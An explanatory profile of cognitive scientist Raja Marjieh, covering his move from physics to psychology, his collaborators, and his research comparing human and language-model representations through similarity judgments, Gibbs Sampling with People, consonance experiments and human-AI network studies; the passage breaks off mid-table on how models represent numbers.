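# Raja Marjieh: career and research on human and machine representations

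## Career, collaborators and current post

Raja Marjieh is a computational cognitive scientist. He uses mathematical models, computer programs and large online experiments to study how minds work. He focuses on representations, the internal forms in which a mind or an AI model holds information about things such as colours, chords or numbers. He came to this subject from physics. Much of his work maps people's representations or tests how closely those of large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to predict text, resemble them.

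In March 2026, Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence together, named Marjieh one of six new Research Fellows. The fellowship lasts up to three years and provides salary, research funds, office space and mentorship, and fellows choose their own research agendas (John, 2026, *Announcing 2026 Kempner Institute Research Fellows*). He was due to start in September 2026. In June, a collaborator's lab page, *People*, still listed him as a PhD candidate at Princeton and gave September as the month of his move. By October, the CoCoSci Lab, his doctoral group at Princeton, listed him under "Alumni and Long-Distance Affiliates". That heading also covers former postdocs and visitors, so the listing shows that he is no longer on the lab's current roster but doesn't confirm that Princeton has awarded his doctorate. His post as of December 2026 is best described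 as Kempner Research Fellow, assuming he started in September as planned.

### From physics to psychology

Marjieh studied at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. His CV of March 2025 lists a joint BSc in physics and electrical engineering (2011–2016) and an MSc in physics (2016–2018), which he completed under the theorist Amos Yarom with a dissertation called *An Entropy Current in Superspace*. He interned in the Decision Analytics Group at IBM's research labs in Haifa for part of 2015, and worked as a research assistant in a Technion laboratory for quantum and ultrafast devices in 2015–2016.

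Marjieh's physics papers from 2016 and 2017 are about light and exotic materials, for example how a device that joins a semiconductor to a superconductor can amplify light. The physics papers with Yarom, from 2018 to 2022, are about the theory of fluids and its links to black holes, including the symmetries behind enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid swirls.

Marjieh changed fields in 2019, when he became lab manager of the Computational Auditory Perception Group at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt. Nori Jacoby led the group, which studied hearing, music and vision, often through online experiments with very large numbers of participants. Marjieh stayed until 2021. Within a year of his arrival, he was joint first author, with Peter Harrison, of *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), which turned a standard statistical algorithm into an experiment by letting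 people carry out its steps. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, chose the paper for an oral presentation.

In 2021 he entered the PhD programme in psychology at Princeton, with Tom Griffiths as his adviser. The last two fluid papers came out in 2022, after he had started the PhD. He was a student researcher at Google Research in 2023, and at Princeton he taught on courses in probabilistic and computational models of cognition. He also advised undergraduates, three of whom, Yoko Urano, Daphne Barretto and Byron Zhang, co-authored conference papers with him in 2024. In October 2025 Marjieh's website described him as a fifth-year PhD candidate who also worked closely with Jacoby's new lab at Cornell.

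Marjieh's awards from his Technion years include the Seiden Family Prize for multi-disciplinary undergraduate projects in 2015 and a fellowship for outstanding master's students from the Israel Council for Higher Education in 2016. Princeton gave him a first-year fellowship in the natural sciences and a graduate funding award from its cognitive science programme, both in 2021, and the Cognitive Science Society gave him a travel award in 2023. Two of his papers from the Princeton period also won distinctions. A study led by Sreejan Kumar, on using language and programs to give machines human-like learning biases, won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2022. Marjieh's 2024 paper on generalization, the way people extend what they know of one thing to similar things, was an Editor's Choice in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*.

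John described three directions for the research Marjieh brings to Harvard: a precise mapping between perception and language, the link between representation and generalization for realistic stimuli, and how representations interact with collective behaviour in mixed populations of people and AI systems. Marjieh had already begun work on the last of these at Princeton. In *Cognition and Networks*, he lists projects on how sung melodies evolve as they pass through a network of singers, on creativity in networks of humans and AI, and on how teams divide up tasks. At least one of the other five fellows works on a related question. Marco Fumero studies when and why machine learning models with different designs and training end up with similar representations.

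### Collaborators

Five people recur in Marjieh's papers on cognition, and most of them had links with one another before he arrived.

Tom Griffiths directs the Computational Cognitive Science Lab (CoCoSci Lab) at Princeton. Central to Griffiths's work is the Bayesian approach to the mind, which treats perceiving and learning as inference in which a person combines expectations with uncertain evidence. A good theory, on this approach, specifies those expectations. Griffiths is an editor of *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, and Marjieh, Jacoby and others contributed a chapter to the book on estimating people's subjective probabilities. Griffiths and Marjieh have written together on generalization, musical pitch, how LLMs represent numbers, and the parallel between diffusion models (AI systems that generate images by removing noise step by step) and serial reproduction, an experiment in which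 each participant reproduces what the previous one produced.

Nori Jacoby is now an assistant professor of psychology at Cornell, where he runs the Cornell Computational Cognition Lab. According to his University of Cambridge profile, he studies how culture and experience shape perception, especially in music, using machine learning, online experiments and fieldwork around the world. He trained in mathematics and physics before doing a doctorate in computational neuroscience. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Dr. Nori Jacoby* page, he was a visiting fellow in Griffiths's lab, then at Berkeley, in 2016, and by 2017 the two were publishing together on serial reproduction. So when Marjieh moved from Frankfurt to Princeton, the two groups already shared methods and papers. Jacoby is a co-author of *Gibbs Sampling with People*, the generalization and pitch papers,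 and a 2024 study of consonance, the pleasantness of notes that sound together.

Marjieh also worked on that consonance study and on *Gibbs Sampling with People* with Peter Harrison, who studies the psychology of music and its computational modelling. Harrison was a researcher at the Max Planck Institute before moving to Cambridge, where he is now Associate Professor and director of the Centre for Music and Science, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Peter Harrison* page. *Gibbs Sampling with People* and the preprint of the consonance paper both credit Harrison and Marjieh with equal contributions.

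Of Marjieh's collaborators, Ilia Sucholutsky is the closest to the work on AI. He trained as a statistician and wrote his doctoral thesis on learning from almost no data. He was a postdoc under Griffiths from July 2021 to August 2024, which covers most of Marjieh's time there, and then taught at New York University. CERIAS's *Ilia Sucholutsky* page lists him as Assistant Professor of Computer Science at Purdue, where he leads the AI Thought Partner Lab. He and Marjieh have written several papers together on whether LLMs can predict people's judgments of how similar things are, including *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (2022) and *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities* (2024). Sucholutsky is also first author of *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (2025), a survey of how to measure whether two minds or models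 represent the same things in the same way. Its 33 authors include Marjieh, Jacoby and Griffiths.

Pol van Rijn came from the same Frankfurt institute. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* listed van Rijn as a PhD student in its neuroscience department in July 2024. Van Rijn's own papers with Jacoby are largely about emotion in the voice and synthetic speech. The papers with Marjieh cover a wider range of subjects: *Gibbs Sampling with People*, the six-modality study, a vocabulary test for online research, and *Words Are All You Need?* (2023), which uses people's verbal descriptions of images, sounds and videos to estimate how similar those things seem.

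The group has kept working together as its members have moved to different places. The *Ilia Sucholutsky* page on rankdblp, an index of computer science papers, lists two 2026 preprints that Marjieh wrote with Jacoby and Sucholutsky, one of them also with Griffiths.

### Representations and similarity judgments

Nobody can directly observe how a person represents red. People cannot report it either, because they know what red looks like but not how their mind stores it. Psychologists therefore study representations indirectly through similarity judgments, which are ratings, by a person or a model, of how alike two things are. These judgments are easy to give, need no technical vocabulary, and work for colours, chords and vegetables.

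Colour is an example of why the answers are informative. People find red and violet rather alike, even though they are at opposite ends of the range of visible wavelengths. If a researcher places the colours on a sheet of paper so that similar ones lie close together, they form roughly a circle instead of a straight line. The circle describes how people represent colour, and the researcher could not have found it by measuring the light alone.

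To get from judgments to a representation, a researcher first builds a similarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every item, in which each cell holds the similarity of one pair. Three colours give nine cells. Three of these compare a colour with itself, and the other six come in matching pairs if red is as similar to blue as blue is to red. That leaves three numbers that matter. The ones below are invented for illustration, as are the model's:

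| Pair | Person's rating (0–10) | Language model's rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 8 | 9 |
| Red and blue | 3 | 4 |
| Orange and blue | 1 | 5 |

Comparing the two matrices means asking whether the pairs that the person rates as more similar than average are also the ones that the model rates as more similar than average. The usual measure is the correlation of the entries,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}},$$

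where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the person's and the model's ratings of pair $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. The person's average here is 4, so the three ratings lie 4 above it, 1 below and 3 below. The model's average is 6, and its ratings lie 3 above, 2 below and 1 below. Multiplying these deviations pair by pair and adding them up gives 12 + 2 + 3 = 17. Dividing by $\sqrt{26 \times 14}$, about 19.1, gives a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement in pattern and 0 no linear relation.

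The correlation doesn't depend on how each side uses the scale. If the model halved all its ratings, the correlation would still be 0.89. This is useful because a cautious rater and a generous one may have the same representation, but it also means that a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the ratings match. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, since unrelated sets of three numbers often correlate strongly by chance.

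What makes the method useful for AI is that the two sides need have nothing else in common. A brain and a language model have no parts that correspond one to one, yet both can yield a table of the same shape for the same items. With a language model there are two ways to fill it in. The researcher can ask for ratings in words, as one would ask a person, or can take the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it stands for a word, an image or a sound, and compute how close they are. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists when they are drawn as arrows:

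$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model represents red by (1, 0), orange by (4, 3) and blue by (0, 1). The cosine is then 0.8 for red and orange, 0 for red and blue, and 0.6 for orange and blue. These values correlate with the person's ratings at only about 0.47, mainly because orange is much closer to blue than red is in the embeddings, while the person rated red as closer to blue than orange is. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

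Researchers can choose both how to collect human similarity judgments and how to compute similarity from a model's embeddings. In *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026), a study of spatial prepositions, 35 native French speakers sorted items into piles instead of rating them, and the similarity of two items was the share of participants who put both in the same pile. The study used plain cosine similarity only as a baseline for models that learn from human judgments how to combine or transform the numbers in the embeddings, because a model may hold the right information without giving it the weight that people do.

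How closely models match people also depends on which kind of agreement is tested. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's judgments of sentences typically correlated with people's at between 0.60 and 0.90 on a surface-level comparison. When similarity structure was compared, correlations between models and people were substantially lower, and lower than those between two groups of people. People disagree among themselves, so a model that matches them as well as they match each other has done about as well as the data can show.

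The main practical problem with similarity matrices is their size. A set of $n$ items has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for ten colours and nearly half a million for a thousand, and each pair usually needs ratings from several people. In some work, Marjieh looks for less laborious ways to fill the matrix, such as predicting the ratings from descriptions in words. Other work does not use the matrix at all. In *New Behavioral Paradigms for Characterizing Representations*, Marjieh treats a representation as a set of subjective probabilities, such as how likely a given shade is to count as "sky blue", and designs experiments in which people's choices amount to samples from them.

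## Experiments that use people as steps in an algorithm

Marjieh calls this approach "algorithms with people". Statisticians often need samples from a probability distribution too large to write out in full, and they get them from algorithms that take many small random steps. People can carry out those steps if they choose with the right probabilities.

In this approach, a person's representation of strawberry as a colour is a distribution $p(x \mid c)$, where $c$ is the word "strawberry" and $x$ is a colour. The probability is high for certain reds and close to zero for blues. A computer screen can show about 16.8 million colours, too many for anyone to rate. A sampler avoids this problem because it mostly visits the likely colours.

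### Gibbs Sampling with People

Harrison, Marjieh and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, started from Gibbs sampling, an algorithm that changes one feature of an item at a time. In their colour experiment, a participant sees a word, a colour and one slider, and moves the slider until the colour matches the word as well as possible. The next participant receives the resulting colour with a slider for a different feature. The sliders controlled hue, saturation and lightness, which fit human colour perception better than red, green and blue do. Red, green and blue are easier to follow on paper, so the invented chain below uses them, on a scale from 0 to 255:

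| Step | Slider | Red | Green | Blue | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | None | 60 | 180 | 200 | Turquoise |
| Person 1 | Red | 230 | 180 | 200 | Pale pink |
| Person 2 | Green | 230 | 50 | 200 | Magenta |
| Person 3 | Blue | 230 | 50 | 70 | Strawberry red |
| Person 4 | Red | 210 | 50 | 70 | Slightly darker red |

Person 1 could not get close to strawberry, because green and blue were fixed, but could pick the best colour on offer. In symbols, each person draws from $p(x_k \mid x_{-k}, c)$, where $x_k$ is the feature on the slider and $x_{-k}$ stands for the others. To see why this works, suppose the current colour is already a fair sample from $p(x \mid c)$. Its fixed features then have probability $p(x_{-k} \mid c)$, and

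$$p(x_k \mid x_{-k}, c)\; p(x_{-k} \mid c) = p(x \mid c),$$

so the new colour is a fair sample too. A long enough chain settles into this distribution from any starting colour, as long as it can reach every colour.

One puzzle is that participants aren't trying to draw random samples. They are trying to find the best setting. Harrison and colleagues resolve this with utility theory, a standard account of choice in economics. Each slider position $i$ has a utility $\ell_i$, which measures how well it fits the word, but a person's sense of that fit also contains random noise. If the noise has a certain standard shape, the person who always picks the best-seeming position will choose position $i$ with probability

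$$p(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{\gamma \ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma \ell_j}},$$

where $\gamma$ is larger when there is less noise. Suppose three positions have utilities of 2, 1 and −2. With $\gamma = 1$, people choose them about 72%, 27% and 1% of the time. With $\gamma = 2$, the first rises to 88% and the last almost disappears.

If the utility is the logarithm of $p(x \mid c)$, the chain samples from a distribution proportional to $p(x \mid c)^\gamma$. Nobody knows $\gamma$ in advance, so the peaks of the recovered distribution are more reliable than its width. Researchers can reduce noise by averaging several people's settings at each step, which pushes the chain towards the single best colour.

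The main competing method was Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People, which Griffiths and Adam Sanborn introduced in 2008. In that method, participants choose between two items, so each trial yields at most one bit of information, and the experimenter has to decide how far apart the two items should be. Harrison and colleagues ran both methods on eight words, including "chocolate", "lavender" and "sunset", with five chains of 30 steps for each word. A new group of 322 people then rated how well the resulting colours matched the words. The slider method reached higher ratings and did so faster, and averaging ten people's settings raised the ratings further. Slider trials take longer, but the basic slider method still did better when the researchers counted participants' time instead of trials. The older method also did worse when they tried other step sizes, reworded the question or combined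 ten people's choices. They acknowledge that it may still be better in some other domains.

In total they ran 25 experiments with 5,178 participants, 2,211 of them in experiments that checked the results. Besides colours, the experiments covered:

- **Voices.** People adjusted seven features of recorded sentences, such as pitch and duration, to make the speaker sound angry, happy or sad.
- **Chords.** A group of 134 people adjusted three-note chords to make them pleasant. The peaks fell close to the notes of the Western scale, although the sliders allowed any pitch in between.
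- **Faces.** People adjusted ten controls of StyleGAN, an AI image generator, to produce faces that looked "serious", "trustworthy" and so on. Harrison and colleagues warn that these faces show participants' stereotypes, and that biases in the generator's training data probably contributed to the large number of white faces.

The method also works without a slider. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), the prize-winning study led by Sreejan Kumar, each participant guessed the colour of one hidden tile on a 4×4 board, and a pass through all 16 tiles gave one sample. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024), GPT-4 replaced the human participants. Marjieh also counts STEP-Tag, a procedure for tagging stimuli, among these methods.

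A chain that passes through many people may not describe any one of them. If half the participants picture sunsets as orange and half as purple, the chain can move between the two colors although no participant has both in mind. Harrison and colleagues treat differences between people as part of the noise, and say that such chains reflect shared representations. To study one person, a researcher can give that person a whole chain. In their voice experiment, Harrison and colleagues had 110 people each complete two chains alone, and repeated the experiment with chains that passed between 57 people. The results did not differ materially. This suggests that mixing people has little effect on the group result for emotional voices, but it doesn't show that the individuals agreed.

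### Which chords sound pleasant

Marjieh was first author of *Timbral effects on consonance disentangle psychoacoustic mechanisms* (Marjieh, Harrison and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study of whether the pleasantness of a chord depends on timbre, the quality that makes a flute sound different from a piano. The team ran 23 online experiments with 4,272 participants, mostly in the United States, and collected 235,440 judgments. They repeated one of the central experiments with 68 people in South Korea.

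For two-note chords, participants heard random intervals of up to 15 semitones (a semitone is the distance between neighbouring piano keys, and 12 make an octave) and rated their pleasantness from 1 to 7. For three-note chords, the researchers instead used Gibbs Sampling with People, because these chords have two intervals and ratings would have been spread too thinly across the possible combinations.

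The study tested two explanations of consonance. A musical note contains several frequencies called partials, which in most Western instruments are close to whole-number multiples of the lowest one. According to the interference theory, a chord is unpleasant when partials from different notes lie close together and beat rapidly against each other, which sounds rough. According to the harmonicity theory, a chord is pleasant when its partials together resemble those of a single note. For ordinary notes, much the same intervals are pleasant under both theories, so the researchers built artificial notes.

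In one experiment, Marjieh and his colleagues stretched the notes so that partials normally an octave apart had a frequency ratio of 2.1 instead of 2. The partials of two such notes line up best at an interval of $12 \log_2 2.1 \approx 12.84$ semitones. The interference theory therefore predicts that people will prefer a wider octave, while the harmonicity models predict no shift. The preferred octave moved from 12.04 semitones to 12.78. Compressed notes led people to prefer a narrower octave, and both effects also appeared in South Korea and with three-note chords.

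Other experiments supported harmonicity. When the researchers made the upper partials quieter, interference models predicted that the differences between intervals would shrink. People liked the new notes more, but still preferred the same intervals. With pure tones, which have only one partial each, people favoured the octave and the fifth (7 semitones), although the interference model predicted no peaks in preference.

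When 1,341 people rated small changes of tuning, they preferred slightly mistuned octaves, at 11.94 and 12.08 semitones, to an exact one, a result neither theory predicted. The preference disappeared with pure tones, which suggests that people enjoy the slow beats that slight mistuning produces between upper partials. Marjieh and colleagues concluded that consonance for Western listeners combines a liking for harmonicity and slow beats with a dislike of fast beats. They adjusted their combined model after seeing some of these results, so its good fit to those results is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves.

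The study also offers evidence about why musical scales differ. The researchers paired an ordinary note with a synthetic version of the bonang, a set of small gongs used in Javanese gamelan music. Listeners who probably had little or no experience with gamelan preferred intervals of 2.6, 4.8 and 12.0 semitones, close to three of the five notes of the Javanese slendro scale. Their ratings had no peaks matching the other two notes. This supports the idea that instruments helped shape scales, though ratings by present-day listeners can't show how the slendro scale developed.

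It is less clear how far the findings extend to other cultures. Most of the Korean participants had probably heard Western music. By contrast, the Tsimané, an indigenous people of the Amazon, dislike roughness but show no preference for consonant chords, according to the review *Embodied Responses to Harmony and (Poly)Rhythm*. The curves also describe groups better than individuals. In the first experiment, group curves from two random halves of the data correlated at 0.87, but the figure for a typical individual was 0.39.

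### Pictures passed on through words

Serial reproduction is older than Gibbs Sampling with People. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used it in the 1930s, having people reconstruct pictures and stories from memory. Xu and Griffiths (2008), in *How memory biases affect information transmission*, analysed the process mathematically. In the Bayesian version, each person sees an item $x_t$, combines it with prior expectations $p(\mu)$ to infer what it shows, and produces $x_{t+1}$ from that inference. Every step loses some of the original and adds some of the expectations. If everyone shares the same expectations, the chain eventually reflects only those expectations. Its drawback compared with Gibbs Sampling with People is that each person must reproduce the whole item instead of adjusting only one feature.

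Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues added language to the chain in *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Machines Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (2024), on which Kumar and Marjieh were equal first authors. In picture-only chains, each participant studied a 7×7 grid of red and white tiles for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory. In mixed chains, one participant described a grid in words and the next built a grid from the description. If people bring the same expectations to pictures and words, both kinds of chain should settle on the same distribution of grids.

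The study had 348 human participants and 100 chains of each kind, with ten grids per chain. The researchers ran the same number of chains with the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Passing through words made people's grids simpler, with more stripes, squares and checkerboards. GPT-4's grids changed less and were easy to describe in both kinds of chain. The difference between people and GPT-4 was statistically significant on all three measures of complexity, though only just on one ($p = 0.044$). Kumar and colleagues concluded that vision and language are more separate in people than in GPT-4.

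In the preprint *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (2024), Kumar and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to copy each grid from the image as rows of ones and zeros, while people rebuilt the grid itself from memory. GPT-4's picture-only chains therefore already passed through text, which may also help explain why adding a description changed so little. Kumar and colleagues themselves cite the simple grids and short chains as limitations.

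### Songs, stories and opinions in networks

In a chain, each person receives an item from only one other person. In the network experiments that Marjieh has worked on, each participant takes one position, chooses among items from neighbouring positions, changes the chosen item and passes it on. The experiments measure what the group produces, which need not match participants' prior expectations because they choose items as well as copy them.

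Marjieh shared first authorship of the singing experiment, *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025). Marjieh, Anglada-Tort and colleagues recruited 1,931 people in the UK to sing and 473 to rate the results. Each singer heard five short melodies, chose one and sang it back, and software turned the singing into clean notes for the next participants. Each network had 49 positions with four neighbours each, arranged in a grid, at random or in seven tight clusters.

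One of the most pleasant melodic shapes grew from about 10% of the melodies to about 30%. In simple chains, where nobody could choose, the most common shape at the end was the one that raters liked least. The clustered network also developed local styles, with neighbours' melodies more alike than in the other networks but more variety across the network as a whole. In separate tests, the researchers gave singers a random melody instead of the one they had chosen, or replaced the singing with random errors of similar size. Either change made the melodies less pleasant and sharply reduced the differences between networks. So the shape of a network mattered mainly in combination with how people choose and copy. Unlike the networks in these experiments, real social networks also change over time and let people talk to each other.

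Marjieh is a co-author, but not the lead author, of three experiments that put AI models in some of the positions. In the earliest, *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), 879 people and a September 2024 version of GPT-4o rewrote a short story about a man who has lost his key. Each network had 25 positions and ran for 25 rounds. Other people rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 5. The AI-only network averaged 3.57, the human-only network 2.48 and the mixed network 2.33.

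The mixed network's stories were about as diverse as the human-only network's at the start and the most diverse of all by the end, while the AI-only network's became less diverse over time. People tended to keep the man, his cat and the key, while GPT-4o drifted towards stories about the cosmos. But the diversity measure compares the words in the stories, so a network with two kinds of writers can score well even if each kind repeats itself. The numbers of participants also imply that there was only one network of each type, so chance could account for some of the differences.

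In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), Li, Marjieh and colleagues had players guess a hidden word, such as "satellite", and scored each guess by how close it was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new round began with the best guess so far. The study had 503 participants, and each main type of group played 200 games. The AI player was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

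Mixed groups' best score per round averaged 87.8, against 65.3 for Gemini alone, on a scale where the right word would score about 202. They also beat human groups on average, although the human groups had caught up by the last two rounds. Gemini alone kept searching near the hint in 99% of rounds, even when the hint was poor. Groups that combined Gemini with GPT-5.1 scored 72.8, so variety among AI models gave part of the benefit.

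Li and colleagues say that people and AI adapted to each other's presence. People in mixed groups made more varied guesses than people in all-human groups, but their scores were no better. Gemini's scores did improve in mixed groups, but it received hints from people there, so it may have scored higher only because it started from better guesses.

The most recent experiment, reported in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026), used 25-position networks filled with statements for and against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Over eight rounds, participants picked the statement that their neighbours would most likely agree with and rewrote it. The human-only network involved 200 people, and the mixed network involved 100 people and the AI model Grok-4-Fast. According to Princeton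 University (2026), the work was a talk at that year's Cognitive Science Society meeting in Rio de Janeiro, and Li and colleagues' study was a poster there.

Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, coded each statement as 1 (for), 0 (neutral) or −1 (against), and the researchers measured polarization as the variance of these codes. Polarization ended at 0.45 in the human-only network and 0.20 in the mixed one. The AI-only network averaged 0.36 over 21 runs, but the researchers ran each of the other two only once. The reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 across the AI-only runs, more than the gap between the human-only and mixed networks. If human networks vary as much, that gap could easily be due to chance. Gaubert and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that repeated runs are needed.

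The instructions also affected polarization, which ended at 0.57 in the AI-only networks when the researchers told Grok to give its own opinion instead of the group's likely view. The human participants received only the instruction about the group's view, and each contributed to a statement once before leaving, so the experiment can't show whether anyone changed their mind about red meat.

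## Comparisons of human judgments with language models

### Descriptions in place of ratings

To compare every pair in a set of 100 items, people have to make 4,950 similarity ratings, and for 1,000 items they have to make 499,500, but they can describe the items one at a time. If people describe similar things in similar words, the similarity between the embeddings of their descriptions can be used in place of their ratings.

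In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (2022), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested whether language models could predict how similar people find images, using six sets of 120 photographs, among them animals, fruits and furniture. They collected about 15 descriptions of each image from 328 people and converted these into embeddings with BERT, a language model from 2018. A second model, ConceptNet Numberbatch, provided embeddings for short labels such as "red onion". The researchers compared the predictions with human similarity ratings from an earlier study.

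Plain cosine similarity predicted the ratings poorly, so the researchers gave each number in the embeddings its own weight, replacing the product $u \cdot v$ with $\sum_k w_k u_k v_k$. They fitted the weights to the human ratings for five sixths of the images. On the remaining images, the two text models together explained 66% of the variation in people's ratings (a correlation of roughly 0.8), while an image-recognition network with weights fitted the same way explained 49%. Without fitted weights, the network did slightly better than text, explaining 37%, compared with 35% for the labels and 23% for the descriptions. The advantage of text therefore depended on training with thousands of human ratings, and the method saved work only on images outside the training set.

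In *Words Are All You Need?* (2022), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues left such weights out of their main analysis because the weights gave unstable results. They also extended the test beyond images to recordings of actors speaking sentences with different emotions and to videos of human activities. They compared people's ratings of 31,320 pairs with the embeddings of 611 pretrained neural networks: 569 for images, 36 for audio and 6 for video.

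To collect short descriptions, they developed STEP-Tag, in which participants take turns building a list of tags for a video. The first participant types at least one tag. Each later participant rates the existing tags from one to five stars, flags irrelevant ones and adds missing ones. Tags that several people flag are removed. A list normally passes through at least ten people and is finished once two of its tags have at least three ratings each and average three stars. Participants earned a cent for each of their tags that others did not flag.

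For videos, similarity based on the final tags correlated with people's ratings at 0.74, compared with 0.44 for tags from the first round and 0.64 for the category labels that came with the videos. The best video network reached 0.65, the best audio network reached 0.51, and the best family of image networks averaged 0.66. In all three media, text-based methods did better on average than the networks. Embeddings that combined the two did best, which suggests that words and sensory features each carry some information that the other lacks. No method matched the level of agreement between people.

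The method could greatly reduce the number of human judgments needed. With five ratings per pair, a full matrix for 1,000 videos would take about 2.5 million judgments. The team estimated one from tags by 221 people and captions by 196, and did the same for 1,000 sounds. They had human ratings for only 100 items of each kind, so most of each large matrix remains unchecked. The method also still needed people to describe the items, because captions from the image-captioning models of the time gave a correlation of only 0.29.

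### Judgments of colour, sound and taste

In a side test for *Words Are All You Need?*, the researchers showed GPT-3 the tags for two images and asked it for a similarity rating. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.62. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) made asking a model directly for similarity ratings their main method, to find out how much a system could learn about perception from text.

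They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For colours, the prompt explained that people had described pairs of colours by hex code, the six-character code that web pages use. It then asked for a similarity rating from 0 to 1, gave three example pairs with their human ratings, and ended with a new pair and a blank. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair. These were the main results:

| Modality | Items | Model | Correlation with people |
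|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

GPT-4 came close to the limit set by the consistency of people's own ratings for both pitch and consonants. The reliability of those ratings was 0.95 for pitch but only a moderate 0.63 for consonants, so the figure for consonants is stronger than it appears. Both sets of ratings were new, so the models could not have memorised them. The other four datasets came from published work, so memorisation may have helped the models there. The loudness result is based on only 28 pairs.

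GPT-4 could still have solved the pitch task by looking up each frequency in a memorized table of musical notes. To test this, the researchers shifted the frequencies by a tenth of a semitone so that they no longer matched any standard note. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.95.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, unlike the two older models. If training on images had caused its better predictions, its lead should have been largest for colour. Its lead over the average of the other two was 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.14 for consonants, so Marjieh and colleagues thought richer training on text was the more likely cause. They also gave GPT-4 the colours in other forms. The correlation was 0.84 with hex codes, 0.79 with names such as "amber", 0.77 with pictures of the colours and 0.53 with words that people associated with them. GPT-4's predictions were therefore about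 as accurate with codes or names as with pictures. The picture test included no example ratings and only one rating per pair, so it doesn't show that pictures are less useful than codes.

Another experiment tested whether the language of the prompt affects how models name colours. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). The researchers asked 103 English speakers, 51 Russian speakers and the models to choose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours. In Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues much as people did. It chose *goluboy* most often for 33 colours and *siniy* for 18, while Russian speakers chose *goluboy* most often for 26 and *siniy* for 29. In English, GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its most frequent choice for 46 colours, compared with only 15 for English speakers.

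GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance. An earlier laboratory study of English speakers agreed with the new human data at about 0.73. GPT-4 gave the same hex codes different names in different languages, but it may have applied two vocabularies to one representation of the colours. It named colours less well when the researchers replaced hex codes with other colour coordinates, probably because web pages often pair hex codes with colours.

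These models are now several generations old. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), larger models again came closer to people, this time in rating how strongly each sense contributes to a concept. GPT-4o still gave higher ratings than people did for hearing, touch and sensations inside the body. Instead of ratings, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used more than 450,000 human choices of the odd one out among three things. Marjieh and colleagues had suggested this kind of test.

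In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026), Simkova, Doerig and colleagues had 63 participants judge the similarity of 100 scenes and, separately, of 100 captions for them. The two sets of judgments converged on a shared structure, which supports the 2022 work's assumption that descriptions can stand in for images.

### Numbers as quantities and as strings

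Language models receive numbers as text, and the same digits can represent a quantity in one place and just a string of characters in another. 911, for example, can be a count or a telephone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked whether models distinguish the two. They had six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, which took a million ratings per model.

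They compared the ratings with two distances. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of characters that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The numerical distance reflects the fact that people distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones, so it depends on ratios:

$$d_{\log}(x, y) = 1 - e^{-|\log x - \log y|} = 1 - \frac{\min(x, y)}{\max(x, y)}.$$

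(The study adds a tiny constant to each number so that the formula also works for 0.) To turn a distance into a similarity, the researchers divided it by the largest distance in the set and subtracted the result from 1. Two pairs show how far the measures can disagree:

| Pair | Edit distance | Numerical distance | String similarity | Numerical similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 3 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 |
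| 199 and 999 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

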